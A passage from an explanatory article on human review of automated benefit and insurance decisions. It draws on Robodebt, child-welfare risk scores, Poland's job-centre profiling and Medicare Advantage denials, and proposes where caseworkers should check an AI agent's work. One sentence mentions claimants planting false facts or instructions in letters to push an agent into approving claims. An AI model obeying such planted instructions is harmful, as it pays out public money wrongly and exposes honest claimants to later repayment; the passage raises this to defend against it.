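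In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court case *Amato v Commonwealth* that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. The evidence was inadequate because an annual total can't establish what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. Automation spread the error quickly, but a person checking the arithmetic wouldn't have found it. Staff used the same averaging when they processed cases by hand in the scheme's first phase.

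When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It also heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves while facing these debts. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

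To be useful, a reviewer would have needed to see payslips before the notice went out and to have the authority to say that the rule itself was wrong. Most checkpoints only let reviewers approve or reject one case. An office should also let caseworkers halt a whole type of decision until a lawyer has looked at it.

### Do caseworkers catch wrong scores?

The best early evidence comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical error had made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it misjudged the risk, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Staff also had the caller's account and the family's records to compare with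 the score.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined the same county in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. If staff had always followed the score, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation would have been 20%. The staff's decisions reduced it to 9%. This shows that people were changing outcomes, though a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes.

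From 2014, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the group, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights organisation, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The reasons included lack of time and fear of superiors. Nobody knows how many of the groupings were wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how often staff caught errors. But the rate at which they left the software's choice in place resembles the "almost all cases" that troubled the judges in SCHUFA. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after the country's Constitutional Tribunal had ruled against the system's legal basis.

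In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. The civil servants in the third experiment didn't do this, perhaps because they took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud.

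Staff seem to correct software when they have information of their own and feel free to use it. None of these studies tested a refusal letter drafted by a language model. Such a letter may be harder to disagree with than a number because it includes reasons.

### Placing the checks in a benefit claim

California's distinction between approvals and denials works well for benefits because a wrong denial can leave a household without money for food or rent that month. The office can more easily bear the loss of public money from a wrong approval while it looks for the mistake.

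Requiring human review only for adverse decisions also saves a great deal of work. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior-authorisation decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests, so a rule that covers only denials needs a clinician for about one decision in 16. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* puts the total for 2024 at nearly 53 million decisions. A benefit office might handle 100,000 claims a year and refuse or reduce the award in 30% of them. If each of those takes 20 minutes to review properly, the reviews would take 10,000 hours a year, the work of about six full-time caseworkers. Reviewing every claim with the same care would take about 21 caseworkers.

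Reviewing awards less closely is risky because a claimant who plants a false fact or an instruction in a letter is trying to get the agent to approve the claim. Honest claimants can suffer too, since they may later have to repay an overpayment, and Robodebt's victims came under suspicion over alleged debts of this kind. The office should therefore check the facts behind an award against payroll or tax records, and its staff should read a random sample of awards.

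| Step | What software can do alone | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read letters and certificates | Read them, with no tool that can send data out | Files in which the displayed and extracted text differ on something that affects the claim |
| Extract income, household and dates | Accept facts that match an outside record for the same period | Facts that don't match, and a random sample of the rest |
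| Ask for more evidence | Send standard requests from a fixed list | Unusual requests, and whether to close a claim when nobody replies |
| Grant in full | Pay, if outside records confirm the facts and the amount is under a set limit | Larger or unconfirmed awards, and a random sample of the rest |
| Grant less than the claimant asked for | Prepare the file | Every case, before the letter goes out |
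| Refuse, stop, cut or reclaim a benefit | Prepare the file | Every case, after the claimant has had a chance to respond |
| Reconsider a decision | Assemble the documents | A different caseworker, starting from the evidence |

In the row on requests for evidence, offices can easily overlook that closing a claim may amount to refusing it. If the agent closes a claim because the applicant didn't answer within 14 days, the applicant gets no money, just as after a formal refusal. Software can send a reminder, but a person should decide whether to close the claim, ideally after trying to telephone the applicant.

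For a refusal, the caseworker should read the main evidence and record her own provisional answer before she sees the agent's recommendation. She should then contact the claimant about whichever fact decides the case. If the agent has misread a monthly wage as a weekly one, a two-minute call will reveal it. The call also gives the claimant something close to the hearing that *Goldberg* required, at a much lower cost.

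This arrangement gives caseworkers an incentive to approve claims, because an award takes them less effort than a refusal. The random sample of awards will show whether they act on it. The arrangement also makes people whose claims are in doubt wait longest. The office can set a deadline for the review and keep paying an existing benefit until a person has decided. For a new claim, it could make a provisional payment if the deadline passes, though it may not get the money back.

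### Why an appeal comes too late

Appeals help only the people who make them. The inspector general of the US health department examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The data covered 19 companies with 29.3 million members, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026). HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that the companies denied 12% of requests in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. Among appealed denials that naviHealth had issued, 97% were reversed. The summary of findings doesn't mention nH Predict or AI.

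At these rates, 100,000 requests would lead to 12,000 denials, 2,160 appeals and about 2,050 reversals. The other 9,840 denials would stand because nobody appealed them. If a quarter of those were wrong, 2,460 wrong denials would go uncorrected, more than the number reversed on appeal.

Insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals, according to HHS OIG's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, so reversal on appeal isn't automatic. The 95% rate for nursing-facility requests therefore suggests that the first reviews were weak, although some appeals may have succeeded because they included missing paperwork. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. If a second review nearly always changes the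 decision, the insurer should do that review before it sends the denial.

Even a successful appeal may not restore what the patient lost. Tunheim excused the Lokken plaintiffs from completing Medicare's four-level appeal process partly because patients who couldn't pay for care themselves had allegedly got worse or died. Later payment can't undo such harm, nor can it return a flat that a benefit claimant has already lost.

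Appeals can also leave the underlying fault in place. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that income averaging couldn't establish a debt. The department didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so the rulings helped only the people who had brought the cases. Robodebt continued for more than two years afterwards. An office that wants to learn from appeals has to examine every similar decision after a reversal, including those nobody challenged.

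### Records of a real decision

A name and a time recorded on a decision show only that somebody clicked. *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* (Knight), an article produced by the vendor CureIS Healthcare, describes insurance reviewers who look closely at the hardest cases and approve the rest as a batch. A lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent three million people. If the allegation is true, each of those denials could still have had a doctor's name on it.

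Knight also points out that many insurers can show today's data and rules but not those in force when they denied a claim. CureIS has a commercial interest in better records, but the point is sound. If an applicant's file changed in April, nobody can judge a refusal from March without the March version. For each refusal, a benefit office should keep:

- the documents, extracted text, rules and agent's recommendation exactly as they stood at the time
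- the sources the caseworker opened and what she asked the claimant
- her provisional answer, saved before she saw the recommendation
- her own explanation of which evidence decided the case
- the name of a person with the power to change the decision, and a way for the claimant to reach her

The caseworker's provisional answer is the most informative item. If it differs from the agent's answer in 15% of cases but her final answer never does, she is deferring to the agent. The office can then check a sample of those cases to see which answer was right. Her explanation is useful only if she writes it herself, because an agent can produce a plausible reason for every refusal.

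The office still can't tell from these records how many errors she misses. It needs a trial with planted errors to find out, as a hospital does, and Green would want the results before the office adopted the agent.

The record should also show how the employer treats the staff who review cases. In the nH Predict case, the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on the pay, evaluation and discipline of the coordinators who recommend care after hospital. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If a benefit office punished caseworkers for disagreeing with its agent, even a complete log of refusals would be poor evidence that the caseworkers had made the decisions.
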